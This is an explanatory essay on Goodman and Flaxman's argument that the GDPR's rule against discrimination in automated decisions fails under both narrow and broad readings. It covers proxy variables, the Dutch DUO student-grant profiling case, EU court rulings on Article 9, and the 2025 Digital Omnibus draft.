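# Goodman and Flaxman on the GDPR, algorithmic discrimination and proxy variables

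## The paper and the data protection rules it discusses

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle information about identifiable people. Soon after its adoption, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, asked what it would mean for machine learning, in which computers find patterns in past cases and use them to predict new ones. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, in automated decisions. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that this protection against discrimination fails whether it is read narrowly or broadly. If it covers only variables that openly record a sensitive characteristic, it is ineffective because other variables carry much of the same information. They considered the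 broad reading, which covers every variable that correlates with a sensitive characteristic, infeasible because nobody could comply and still have a useful model.

The discrimination argument appears in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016). Goodman worked at the Oxford Internet Institute and Flaxman in the university's Department of Statistics. They presented the paper at a 2016 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and *AI Magazine* published it in 2017. Most people who cite it do so for the "right to explanation", but the discrimination argument comes first, and Goodman and Flaxman used it to show why people need explanations of algorithmic decisions.

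Goodman and Flaxman were writing for engineers, and they gave them reasons to pay attention to the GDPR. It applies to companies outside the EU that process the data of people living in the EU. Its maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. As a regulation, it binds people and companies directly, whereas an EU directive requires each member state to pass its own law.

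### Profiling, sensitive data and automated decisions

Article 4 of the GDPR defines profiling as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. Credit scoring is profiling, and so is using a program to rank job applicants.

Article 9(1) lists the sensitive data that the law calls "special categories". These include data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data that serve to identify a person, health data, and data about sex life or sexual orientation. Article 9(1) forbids processing any of these data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The two exceptions relevant here are the person's explicit consent, in point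 (a), and a substantial public interest with a basis in law, in point (g).

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Paragraph 2 allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under paragraph 3, an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

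The discrimination argument depends on paragraph 4. Even where an exception in paragraph 2 applies, the organisation may not base the decision on special categories of data unless it has suitable safeguards and either explicit consent under point (a) or a substantial public interest under point (g).

An online lender may let software refuse an application without human review if automation is necessary for the contract and the lender offers the safeguards. If the software also uses the applicant's medical history, necessity for the contract is no longer enough, and the lender needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If the software instead uses the applicant's postcode, in a city where postcodes closely track ethnic origin, the wording of paragraph 4 does not settle whether the decision is based on a special category. Under what Goodman and Flaxman call the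 minimal interpretation it is not, since a postcode is not explicitly sensitive, but under the maximal interpretation it is, since postcode and ethnic origin correlate.

Article 22 is narrower than parts of the paper suggest. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that it could prohibit "a wide swath of algorithms currently in use", and they named recommendation systems, online advertising and social networks alongside credit and insurance. Credit and insurance fit reasonably well, but a film recommendation hardly affects anyone as significantly as a legal decision does. A bank that has an employee weigh each case and make the real decision falls outside all of Article 22, including paragraph 4. Article 9's general restriction on handling sensitive data still applies to that bank.

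### Recital 71

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which guide interpretation but do not bind by themselves. The first half of Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, restates the right against solely automated decisions. Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment software that runs without human involvement. It mentions fraud and tax evasion as areas where governments may authorise such decisions, adds an explanation of the decision to the list of safeguards, and excludes children from solely automated decisions.

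Under the rest of the recital, the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling, correct whatever makes the data inaccurate, and keep the risk of errors low. It should also secure the data. In the 2016 wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it should do so in a way that prevents discriminatory effects on people, on grounds including ethnic origin, political opinion, health status and sexual orientation, "or that result in measures having such an effect". According to the last sentence, automated decisions based on special categories of personal data should be allowed only under specific conditions.

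Goodman and Flaxman quoted the phrase about discriminatory effects but left out its closing words, whose grammar is poor. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2018) treated the passage as an obvious error in every language version. The corrected English, which ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* reproduces, makes preventing discriminatory effects a separate task, whereas the 2016 text tied it to data security. The ending now reads "or processing that results in measures having such an effect".

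The omission is small but affects the argument. Goodman and Flaxman took recital 71 to address discrimination from profiling "that makes use of sensitive data". Its wording is broader, covering discriminatory effects on people on grounds such as ethnic origin, and processing that leads to measures with such effects, regardless of which variables went into the model. On its face, then, recital 71 covers the postcode lender if its refusals have a discriminatory effect by ethnic origin, whatever the answer under Article 22(4). Goodman and Flaxman also wrote that the recital "explicitly requires" controllers to act, although it uses the word "should" and they conceded in the same sentence that a preamble is not law.

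### Three versions and the wrong law

Goodman and Flaxman posted three versions of the paper online during 2016, and the law they quoted changed between versions. In version 1, dated 28 June, they presented an "Article 11" on automated individual decision-making as the GDPR's rule. Article 11 of the GDPR actually covers processing that does not require identifying anyone. The text they quoted matches word for word Article 11 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). This directive governs how police, prosecutors and other authorities that deal with crime and criminal penalties handle personal data. It does not apply to a bank deciding on loans or an employer choosing between applicants.

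Article 11 of the directive has three paragraphs. The first requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards. The second bars authorities from basing such decisions on special categories of data unless suitable safeguards are in place. The third prohibits any profiling that leads to discrimination against people based on such data.

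The reference in version 1 has the same fault. Goodman and Flaxman cited a revised version of Council document 5418/16. The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2016) has that number, but it is the text of the police directive, and its editorial notes list the GDPR as 5419/16. The Council of the European Union's *Statement of the Council's reasons* (2016) for the GDPR also has a 5419 number. The two laws are easy to confuse. The Council adopted its positions on both on 8 April 2016, and the European Parliament's *Personal data protection* (2016) describes the directive as part of a series of measures that included the GDPR. The two laws also share their definition of profiling.

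In version 2, which followed on 12 July, Goodman and Flaxman replaced the directive's Article 11 with the GDPR's Article 22 and added recital 71, but kept the dilemma. In version 3, from August, they named the two readings "minimal" and "maximal" and added an argument about what they call uncertainty bias. It includes a simulation of loan decisions in which a cautious lending rule excludes a small group.

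The correction was incomplete. In a version 3 footnote on whether consent is enough, Goodman and Flaxman quote a sentence as coming from the GDPR. It says that a person's consent should not "in itself" be a legal basis for handling sensitive data. The sentence comes from recital 37 of the European Union's police directive, where it ends with "such sensitive personal data by competent authorities". The footnote leaves out "personal" and "by competent authorities", and the second omission hides that the sentence is about the police. The restriction makes sense for the police because, as recital 35 of the directive explains, someone who has to comply with a legal obligation has no free choice, so their agreement means little. The footnote is wrong about the GDPR, since explicit consent is the first exception in Article 9(2) and one of the two that can satisfy Article 22(4). It is still true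 that consent does not release the controller from providing safeguards, but that is a weaker point.

Other traces of the directive remain in version 3. Goodman and Flaxman print Article 22(4) of the GDPR in full in a figure, but in summarizing it they mention only the need for suitable safeguards and omit the requirement of consent or public interest. Theirs would be a fair summary of Article 11(2) of the directive instead. In the part on explanation, they give Article 13 of the GDPR the title of the directive's Article 13, "Information to be made available or given to the data subject", and their title for Article 12 also comes from the directive. This doesn't affect the paper's statistics, but a reader should check its legal quotations against the GDPR before relying on them.

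### What the mix-up changes

The GDPR's articles contain no equivalent of the directive's ban on profiling that results in discrimination. Article 5 requires, in general terms, that processing be lawful and fair. Recital 75 lists discrimination among the harms that processing may cause, and under recital 84 controllers should assess the risk beforehand if it is likely to be high. The sentence in recital 71 comes closest to a ban on discriminatory results, but it is not binding by itself.

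The dilemma therefore concerns a narrower rule in versions 2 and 3 than it did in version 1. Had the directive's third paragraph been part of the GDPR, a rejected applicant could have pointed to a lender's results and asked a data protection authority to prohibit the profiling. The GDPR's binding rule specific to automated decisions concerns what the decision is based on, so the applicant has to show that the lender based it on special category data. If the complaint is about the pattern of refusals, the more natural route is equality law's concept of indirect discrimination, which covers neutral-looking rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. When Goodman and Flaxman write that "the non-discrimination requirement is ineffective" under the minimal interpretation, they mean Article 22(4) together with a recital. The dilemma does not apply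 to EU law's other non-discrimination requirements.

The dilemma remains after the correction, because Article 22(4) does leave open how far "based on" reaches. The postcode example is as difficult for it as for any rule in the directive. The directive's ban would not have fully resolved the problem either, since it too applies to discrimination "on the basis of special categories", which raises the same question about postcodes. Recital 38 of the directive also subjects the ban to the conditions in Articles 21 and 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 52 permits proportionate limits on rights.

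### Finances, sex and age

Goodman and Flaxman's explanation of the minimal interpretation wrongly treats finances as one of the special categories in Article 9. Its examples of explicitly sensitive variables are those that code for "race, finances, or any of the other categories" in that article. The slip may come from the definition of profiling, which includes "economic situation" among the things that profiling can evaluate, but not everything that an organisation may profile is a special category. The error affects the paper's main illustration, a lender whose use of geographic data produces results informed by "race and income", because only race raises an Article 9 question. If income did too, a lender that automated its decisions could not consider an applicant's salary without explicit consent or a law in the public interest. Removing finances also makes the maximal interpretation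 a little less sweeping than the paper implies, though it remains very broad because many variables correlate with ethnic origin or health.

Sex and age are also missing from Article 9 itself and from the grounds in recital 71. Goodman and Flaxman define discrimination as unfair treatment because of membership in a group, and give race and gender as examples. They cite Article 21 of the Charter, which includes both sex and age among the prohibited grounds. The GDPR also treats union membership as a special category, though Article 21 does not name it.

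On the minimal interpretation, therefore, a lender could enter every applicant's sex and date of birth into its model without triggering Article 22(4). Equality law governs whether the lender may treat women or older applicants worse as a result.

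## Why removing the sensitive variable does not remove discrimination

Under the minimal interpretation, a lender satisfies Article 22(4) by leaving ethnic origin, health and the other Article 9 categories out of its model. Goodman and Flaxman objected that deleting a variable does not make a model's predictions uncorrelated with it. In their lending example, decisions that depend on area will also differ by race if one area has many minority residents, even if the lender has no record of anyone's race.

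A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. In one town, 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans. The south has 400 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the north has 100 from group A and 400 from group B. A lender that knows only each applicant's district approves everyone in the south and no one in the north. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, even though its model has no group variable.

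The district is a proxy, which is a variable or combination of variables that carries information about a sensitive characteristic without recording it directly. Anyone who knows an applicant's district can guess their group correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

### Why a lender might favour the south

Goodman and Flaxman conflate several explanations for a result like this one. One is that the lender may want to avoid group B and use the district to do it. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice, called redlining, as the denial of services to neighbourhoods considered "risky" because of their racial or ethnic composition. Banning the group variable does not stop such a lender, because the lender can use the district instead.

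The lender may also have no interest in groups. It trains a model on past repayments, and if southern borrowers repaid more often, the model gives weight to the district. Deleting the group variable can even make a proxy more useful. Weerts and colleagues give the example of an insurer that predicts health costs from membership of a patient support group, which is a proxy for the gene mutation that causes Huntington's disease. If the insurer removes the mutation from its data, membership becomes more useful to the model because it supplies information that the mutation would have supplied directly.

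Some correlated predictors work differently. In another of their examples, a hiring model favors applicants with a wide vocabulary, which disadvantages religious applicants if, as the example assumes, education both widens vocabulary and weakens belief. Vocabulary predicts qualifications because of its link to education, not religion. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, who drew this distinction, would call this a form of indirect discrimination but not proxy discrimination. Removing religion from the data does not change the disadvantage.

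The remaining explanation is that the model learns to predict outcomes that were themselves discriminatory. Suppose that the town's loan officers used to approve 90% of group A and 30% of group B wherever they lived, although both groups repaid equally well. They approved 390 of the 500 southerners and 210 of the 500 northerners. The lender now trains a model to predict the officers' decisions from the district alone. If the model always picks the more likely decision, it approves everyone in the south and rejects everyone in the north. Group B's approval rate falls from a third of group A's under the officers to a quarter under the model. Deleting the group variable did not change the officers' past decisions, which the model imitates. Goodman and Flaxman had this in mind when they wrote that an accurate classifier will reproduce discrimination in its training data "by design".

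Ruf and Detyniecki (2020), in *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness*, give a more realistic case. A company that has long underpaid women builds a tool that reads CVs and proposes starting salaries. The tool leaves out gender, but a CV may still hint at it through hobbies, the grammatical endings of words in many languages, or, where only men do military service, the age at which someone started university. Ruf and Detyniecki doubt that anyone could remove enough of these clues by hand to guarantee a fair result.

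### How to measure a proxy

Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well a variable can reconstruct the sensitive characteristic, from proxy use, which is how far the variable influences the decision. A variable can have the capacity without the model using it. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes two hypothetical banks. The first lends in one mainly white postcode and one mainly black postcode, and refuses loans in another mainly white postcode and another mainly black one. Postcode reveals race and also decides the loan, yet the bank's choice of postcodes has nothing to do with race. The second bank favours white postcodes and hides this by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Its approval rates can look equal across races even though it is using race.

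The simplest measure of capacity is a contingency table, which counts how often each pair of values occurs together. Weerts and colleagues made one that compares sex with relationship to the householder in the Adult dataset, a standard test set for machine learning with records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census.

| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
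| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

Mutual information summarizes such a table in one number. It measures how much knowing the proxy P reduces uncertainty about the sensitive characteristic S. The formula is I(S;P) = H(S) − H(S|P), where H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. In the invented town, using natural logarithms, H(S) is 0.693 and H(S|P) is 0.500. The mutual information is therefore 0.193, so knowing the district removes 28% of the uncertainty about the group.

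Weerts and colleagues report mutual information of 0.271 between relationship and sex, compared with 0.112 for marital status, 0.099 for occupation and 0.005 for education. Relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex, considerably more than the district does in the town. This percentage is based on a maximum of about 0.64 for sex in this dataset, not the maximum of 1 that Weerts and colleagues describe, because the 0.271 fits their table only with natural logarithms.

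Even a correctly scaled average hides differences between groups. Husbands and wives make up 45% of the dataset, and the relationship variable correctly indicates sex for all but four of them. It is much less predictive for people who are not in a family. A perfect match can also be weak evidence. All 23 people from Laos in the data fall into the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but Weerts and colleagues point out that 23 is a very small number.

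Combined proxies are harder to find, because each variable may look harmless when tested alone. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that started to admit girls in a particular year. Once the school has many female graduates, neither attendance nor age alone is a good predictor of sex, but a former pupil above a certain age must be a man. They suggest training a second model to predict the sensitive characteristic from the other inputs, ideally a model of the same type as the one in use, so that it can pick up the same patterns. If the second model predicts well, the inputs together can act as a proxy. However, the number of combinations grows so fast that a search through all of them will find some that match the characteristic only by chance.

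### An experiment with and without the variable

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, tested the effect of deleting the sensitive variable from the Adult data. Their models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, as a stand-in for a bank's credit decision. Bias was measured by disparate impact, here the share of women with the favourable result divided by the share of men. In the census records themselves, the ratio was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.38). All four types of model trained on the full data produced a lower ratio, so they widened the existing gap.

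Besse and colleagues then removed gender and retrained three of the models: logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. Both the disparate impact and the accuracy "remained almost unchanged". The remaining variables were enough to preserve the disparity, even without the relationship variable, the strongest single proxy for gender in the table. They had already dropped it during data cleaning as redundant with gender and marital status. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not help either.

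The experiment shows that deleting the sex variable does little to reduce the gap, but not how much of the gap is discrimination. Men in the 1994 census were far more likely than women to earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted every income correctly would also score 0.36. Besse and colleagues present deletion as what the GDPR recommends, although sex is not an Article 9 category. Their finding applies to ethnic origin or health only where the remaining variables predict those as well as they predict sex.

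### The Dutch student grant checks

The Dutch student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who were not entitled to it, DUO gave each recipient a risk score based on type of education, age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. Ethnic origin was not an input. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that DUO scored more than 350,000 students this way between 2012 and 2023, and that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years.

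When journalists raised the matter in 2023, members of the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government whether it was not rather naive to say that ethnicity played no role because it was not in the algorithm.

Algorithm Audit published the figures a year later in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit that DUO had engaged, and several of its staff also worked on the 2025 paper. It obtained group-level data on students' origins from Statistics Netherlands. Among the 248,650 recipients in 2014, the profile classed students with a non-European migration background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit traced this difference to two of the three criteria, because students with a non-European background were much more likely to be in the lowest levels of vocational education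 and to live near their parents.

The score was only part of the problem. DUO employees chose whom to check from the ranked list, following instructions that, for example, excluded student houses from home visits. They picked students with a non-European background for a visit 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and 5.5 times as often even among students the profile had classed as high risk. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice among individual officials was responsible, but it did not investigate the cause. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. The random sample was too small to show whether they misused the grant more often than others.

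The Dutch data protection authority published its own findings on 11 November 2024. According to the summary in DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022 using criteria based on "experience and common sense". The authority found no objective justification for these criteria and held that the processing violated the general requirement of lawfulness and fairness in Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR. The Dutch technology site Computable adds that DUO had never evaluated the algorithm, and that the authority found both direct discrimination in the criteria and indirect discrimination by origin. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) quotes the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that DUO had not registered students' migration background but had used other data to distinguish between them. Article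 22(4) would have been an awkward basis for the case because employees chose whom to visit, so the decision was not solely automated.

DUO's score did not use machine learning. In a March 2024 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the education minister described it as a set of rules that did not learn from data. Officials chose the criteria, and none of the investigations suggests that they intended them as proxies for origin. The government told the Tweede Kamer in June 2024 that the statistical link between one of the criteria, type of education, and misuse was too weak to justify treating students differently.

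In *Studiefinanciering*, a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap dated 2 April 2026, the education minister accepted that the state is liable for the harm. DUO had selected nearly 25,000 students for home visits between 2012 and 2023, and about 10,000 of them had to repay money or pay a fine. The government is reversing those penalties. It will also offer €2,000 plus interest to each student it penalised and €500 to each student who only had a visit, at an expected cost of €80 million, about half of it for administration. DUO now chooses addresses for home visits at random, without individual profiles, according to its page *Student finance and the student travel product*.

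### What the minimal interpretation does achieve

Goodman and Flaxman go too far in calling the rule "ineffective" on this reading. If the lender in the invented town could use the group itself, it could approve every A and reject every B. Using only the district, the widest gap in approval rates it can produce is 80% against 20%. If both groups were spread evenly across the two districts, it could produce no gap at all. The rule does protect people where proxies are weak, but this protection shrinks as the lender adds inputs. Datta and colleagues expect that any protected group becomes predictable given enough inputs.

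The minimal interpretation is also clear and easy to check. As Datta and colleagues note, direct use of a protected characteristic is not difficult to recognise. An auditor can look for the variable among the inputs, or change its value and see whether the decision changes. Neither check requires deciding how much correlation is too much, and a lender can run both before it handles any applications. That certainty is useful given the size of the GDPR's fines.

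The minimal interpretation arguably also covers some variables that a lender derives from the data it collects. Ruf and Detyniecki mention a method, of disputed reliability, that estimates a person's race from their surname and location. A lender that fed this estimate into its model would be using a variable that codes for race. If it fed in the surname and location directly, a flexible model might infer much the same thing internally, and the minimal interpretation would not cover that.

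Passing these checks therefore proves very little about outcomes. Besse and colleagues modified their models to give each person the better of two predictions, one made with the recorded gender and one with the opposite. Changing the gender field never changes the decision, so these models pass the auditor's test by construction, but the disparate impact hardly changed.

Ruf and Detyniecki concede that deleting the sensitive variable can be enough for conventional software with fixed rules and a manageable amount of data, as long as nobody is trying to discriminate. DUO's profile fits that description, yet deletion was not enough. Having only three criteria to examine helped Algorithm Audit identify the two responsible once it had data on students' origins.

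## Whether the law can reach every correlated variable

If leaving out a sensitive variable is not enough, organisations could leave out its proxies as well. Goodman and Flaxman took the maximal interpretation to require this, because it treats every variable that correlates with a category in Article 9 as sensitive. They objected that the model would lose useful information, that nobody can find every correlation in a large dataset in advance, and that companies would be reluctant to give up good predictors.

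### The price of dropping the postcode

Goodman and Flaxman relied on the computer scientists Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer for the objection about lost information. Calders and Verwer observed that a postcode can reveal race and still give "useful, non-discriminatory information on loan defaulting". Suppose that in the invented town 95% of southern applicants and 85% of northern applicants repay, whichever group they belong to. A lender that approves only the south makes 500 loans and has 25 defaults. Without the postcode, it cannot tell the applicants apart, so it has to approve everyone or no one. If it approves everyone, it makes 1,000 loans with 100 defaults, and its default rate rises from 5% to 10%.

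The effect of dropping the postcode depends on how much the lender loses on a default. If it loses eight times what it earns on a repaid loan, dropping the postcode cuts its profit from the equivalent of 275 repaid loans to 100. At twelve times, approving everyone loses money, so the lender would approve no one, and 475 southerners who would have repaid would get no loan. At five times, northern loans are profitable anyway, so the postcode makes no difference.

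The loss also has to be weighed against the gain from approving everyone. Another 400 people from group B and 100 from group A get a loan, and 425 of these 500 repay. Goodman and Flaxman warn that the predictor may become "virtually useless". They are right about this lender, which had only one input, but a useless predictor does not always do serious harm to the lender or its customers.

A real lender has other inputs, but the maximal interpretation would remove many of those too, because it sets no minimum strength of correlation. In the Adult census data, education is only weakly correlated with sex, but the correlation is still far stronger than chance would produce in so many records. The same problem would arise with ethnic origin and health, since nearly all variables in a large enough dataset are at least slightly correlated. A rule limited to strong correlations would be easier to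 follow, but someone would have to choose the cut-off, and variables that each fall below it could still act as a proxy when combined.

### Hidden correlations, reluctant companies and consent

Goodman and Flaxman expected large datasets to contain links much less obvious than the one between geography and income, such as a link between IP address and race. They cite Deloitte consultants who told a conference of actuaries that they could predict a life insurance applicant's health from thousands of sources, such as shopping history, about as accurately as a medical exam. The consultants were describing their own service, so their accuracy claim deserves some caution. This case is also easier for the law than it looks, because an insurer that sets out to estimate an applicant's health produces a health estimate about a named person, and a regulator can deal with that estimate without listing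 the sources. It is harder for the law to deal with a model that picks up information about health, without anyone noticing, while predicting something else.

Goodman and Flaxman claim that finding and excluding every such variable "*a priori* may be impossible". Measuring the problem is more realistic, for example with the second model that Weerts and colleagues suggest. But this only measures how predictable ethnic origin is, without identifying which variables to delete, and the lender needs to know some people's ethnic origin to measure it.

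The point about reluctant companies is weaker, because a company's unwillingness to comply does not make a rule infeasible. Goodman and Flaxman observed that browsing patterns are very good predictors for recommendation systems and also correlate with sensitive categories, but most recommendations fall outside Article 22.

They also assumed that removal is the only way to comply, although Article 22(4) accepts explicit consent. Even under the maximal interpretation, a lender could keep the postcode if the applicant agreed. The consent exception does not make that interpretation defensible. Consent must be free, so the lender would have to offer applicants who decline another route, such as assessment by an employee. And because almost every variable correlates with something in Article 9, the lender would be asking for consent to almost everything, which would give applicants little protection.

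### Judging decisions by their results

Goodman and Flaxman's dilemma has three premises:

1. The GDPR's rule against discrimination covers either explicitly sensitive variables alone, or those variables and everything correlated with them.
2. If it covers explicitly sensitive variables alone, it is ineffective.
3. If it covers everything correlated with them, it is infeasible.

If the premises are true, the rule fails. Goodman and Flaxman concluded from this that people need explanations of algorithmic decisions, not that non-discrimination measures are pointless. But premise 1 is false, while premises 2 and 3 are overstated but roughly right for models with many inputs.

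Both of their readings depend on what went into the model. Legality can instead depend on whether the decisions put a group at a disadvantage and, if so, whether there is a good enough reason. The end of recital 71 suggests this approach, because it covers processing that results in measures with discriminatory effects. EU equality law already works this way through the concept of indirect discrimination.

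The EU Court of Justice applied the concept to a neighbourhood in *CHEZ* (C-83/14), a 2015 ruling on electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground in most places. In one district, where most residents were Roma, it put them on poles at six or seven metres, and said this was to stop tampering and illegal connections. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. The Court held that she could rely on the EU's Race Equality Directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

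The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian authorities but gave them a test that did not depend on whether "district" was a sensitive variable. If the company had chosen the district because of its residents' ethnic origin, this was direct discrimination. If it had not, the practice was still indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. Preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims, but the company also had to show that no less restrictive measure would work and that the harm to residents, including the stigma, was not excessive.

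The postcode lender would face the same questions. Its approval rates put group B at a disadvantage. If northerners really do default three times as often, the lender has a legitimate aim and using the postcode serves it, but a court would still ask whether the applicant's own income or payment record would serve that aim with less harm. In the version of the town where the model learned from prejudiced loan officers, the lender has no justification if both districts repay equally well. Only a test of results can distinguish the two lenders, because the minimal interpretation lets both use the postcode and the maximal interpretation lets neither.

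### What equality law does not cover

A defender of the dilemma can reply that recital 71 does not bind and that equality law is a different body of law with gaps of its own. The gaps are considerable. The EU's equality directives protect different characteristics in different fields, and they do not match Article 9:

| Characteristic | Special category in Article 9 | EU equality directives at work | EU equality directives for loans and other services |
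|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health | Yes | Only disability | No |
| Political opinion | Yes | No | No |
| Sex | No | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | Yes | No |

National laws often go further than the directives. Under the directives alone, an applicant whose religion put them at a disadvantage with the postcode lender would have no claim, while one from an ethnic minority would.

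Discrimination through a correlated variable is also hard to prove. Claimants must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the other side. In *Meister* (C-415/10), a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, the Court held that she had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer. A rejected borrower is usually worse off, because they can't infer the pattern of decisions from one refusal. Measuring the pattern in the Dutch student grant checks required data from the national statistics office.

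In *Teaching fairness to artificial intelligence* (2018), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker raised the difficulty of proving discrimination and the risk that a company could justify a disparity by citing the accuracy of its predictions. He proposed using the GDPR to enforce equality law through impact assessments, audits and the investigative powers of data protection authorities. The Dutch authority later did something close to this when it found indirect discrimination in the student grant checks and a breach of Article 5, which is binding, unlike a recital. This is one authority's decision about one public body, but it answers the objection that the GDPR has no binding rule for examining results.

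Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Why fairness cannot be automated* (2021), pointed out that European courts have no uniform threshold for how large a disparity must be and no fixed way to choose the groups for comparison. The courts decide case by case, so a developer cannot turn the legal test into code, and better enforcement would not change that. The test of results is feasible, but it does not give a lender the certainty in advance that the minimal interpretation does.

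### How the EU Court has widened Article 9

The Court has also changed the answer to Goodman and Flaxman's question about inputs. *OT* (C-184/20), decided on 1 August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests. The authorities published the declarations online with details of the person's spouse or partner. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the Court ruled that publishing a partner's name means processing special category data, because the name makes it possible to deduce someone's sexual orientation. Article 9 covers data that are "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information.

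A partner's name is not an explicitly sensitive variable, so after *OT* the minimal interpretation no longer describes Article 9 correctly. The ruling did not make clear how far it extends. Inside Privacy suggested that an organisation might stay outside Article 9 if it kept the data private and forbade its staff to draw inferences, but did not treat this as certain. It also noted a tension between the ruling and guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which treat video footage as special category data only if someone uses it to deduce such information.

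Later rulings made that solution less promising. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that Article 9 applies when Facebook collects data about a user's visits to other websites or apps and links them to the user's account, if a visit reveals information in an Article 9 category. The article applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), the Court held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines, placed with a pharmacy through Amazon, were health data. A customer might have been buying for someone else, but a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customer was enough. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025), the Court held that an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services also counted as sensitive data.

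In all these cases, information about an identifiable person lets someone draw a conclusion about that person or someone close to them. A postcode in the invented town supports a weaker conclusion, that a northerner is 80% likely to belong to group B, and only because of who happens to live there. After *Lindenapotheke* a lawyer could argue that 80% is also a certain degree of probability, and the Court has given no figure. But if a postcode revealed ethnic origin in the legal sense, every courier in town would need an Article 9 exception to deliver a parcel. None of the rulings makes a correlation across a population sufficient by itself.

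The law on inputs now lies somewhere between the two interpretations. Article 22(4) takes its categories from Article 9(1), so a lender whose automated decisions use pharmacy orders probably needs explicit consent or a law in the public interest, while one that uses postcodes probably does not. This distinction becomes harder to maintain as datasets grow. If shopping history, location and browsing together predict an applicant's health as well as Deloitte's consultants claimed, they allow a conclusion about that applicant's health, even though each is only weakly correlated with it. The Court has not yet decided whether the restriction covers a lender that could draw this conclusion from its data but never does.

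### The attempt to narrow Article 9

In November 2025 the European Commission nearly reversed this case law through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. An internal draft leaked, and noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, compared it with the current law in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025). Article 9(1) now protects data "revealing" characteristics such as ethnic origin and political opinions, but the draft protected only data that "directly reveals in relation to a specific data subject" such a characteristic. The same restriction would have applied to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. PYMNTS, a payments news site, quoted a passage that excluded information derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". The Court had used very similar words in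 *OT* to describe what Article 9 does cover.

This would have made something close to the minimal interpretation law. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explained that characteristics inferred through profiling would no longer automatically count as sensitive. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, objected that most data about sensitive characteristics come from correlations, such as shopping preferences that may indicate a pregnancy or location data that may place someone in a gay bar or a hospital. In Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Package of the EU Commission* (2025), the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argued that large platforms would benefit most, because they can infer sensitive information without collecting it. She conceded that the current wording is hard to apply, and saw little sense in treating a food delivery to a psychiatric hospital like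 the health profiles that Meta or Google build.

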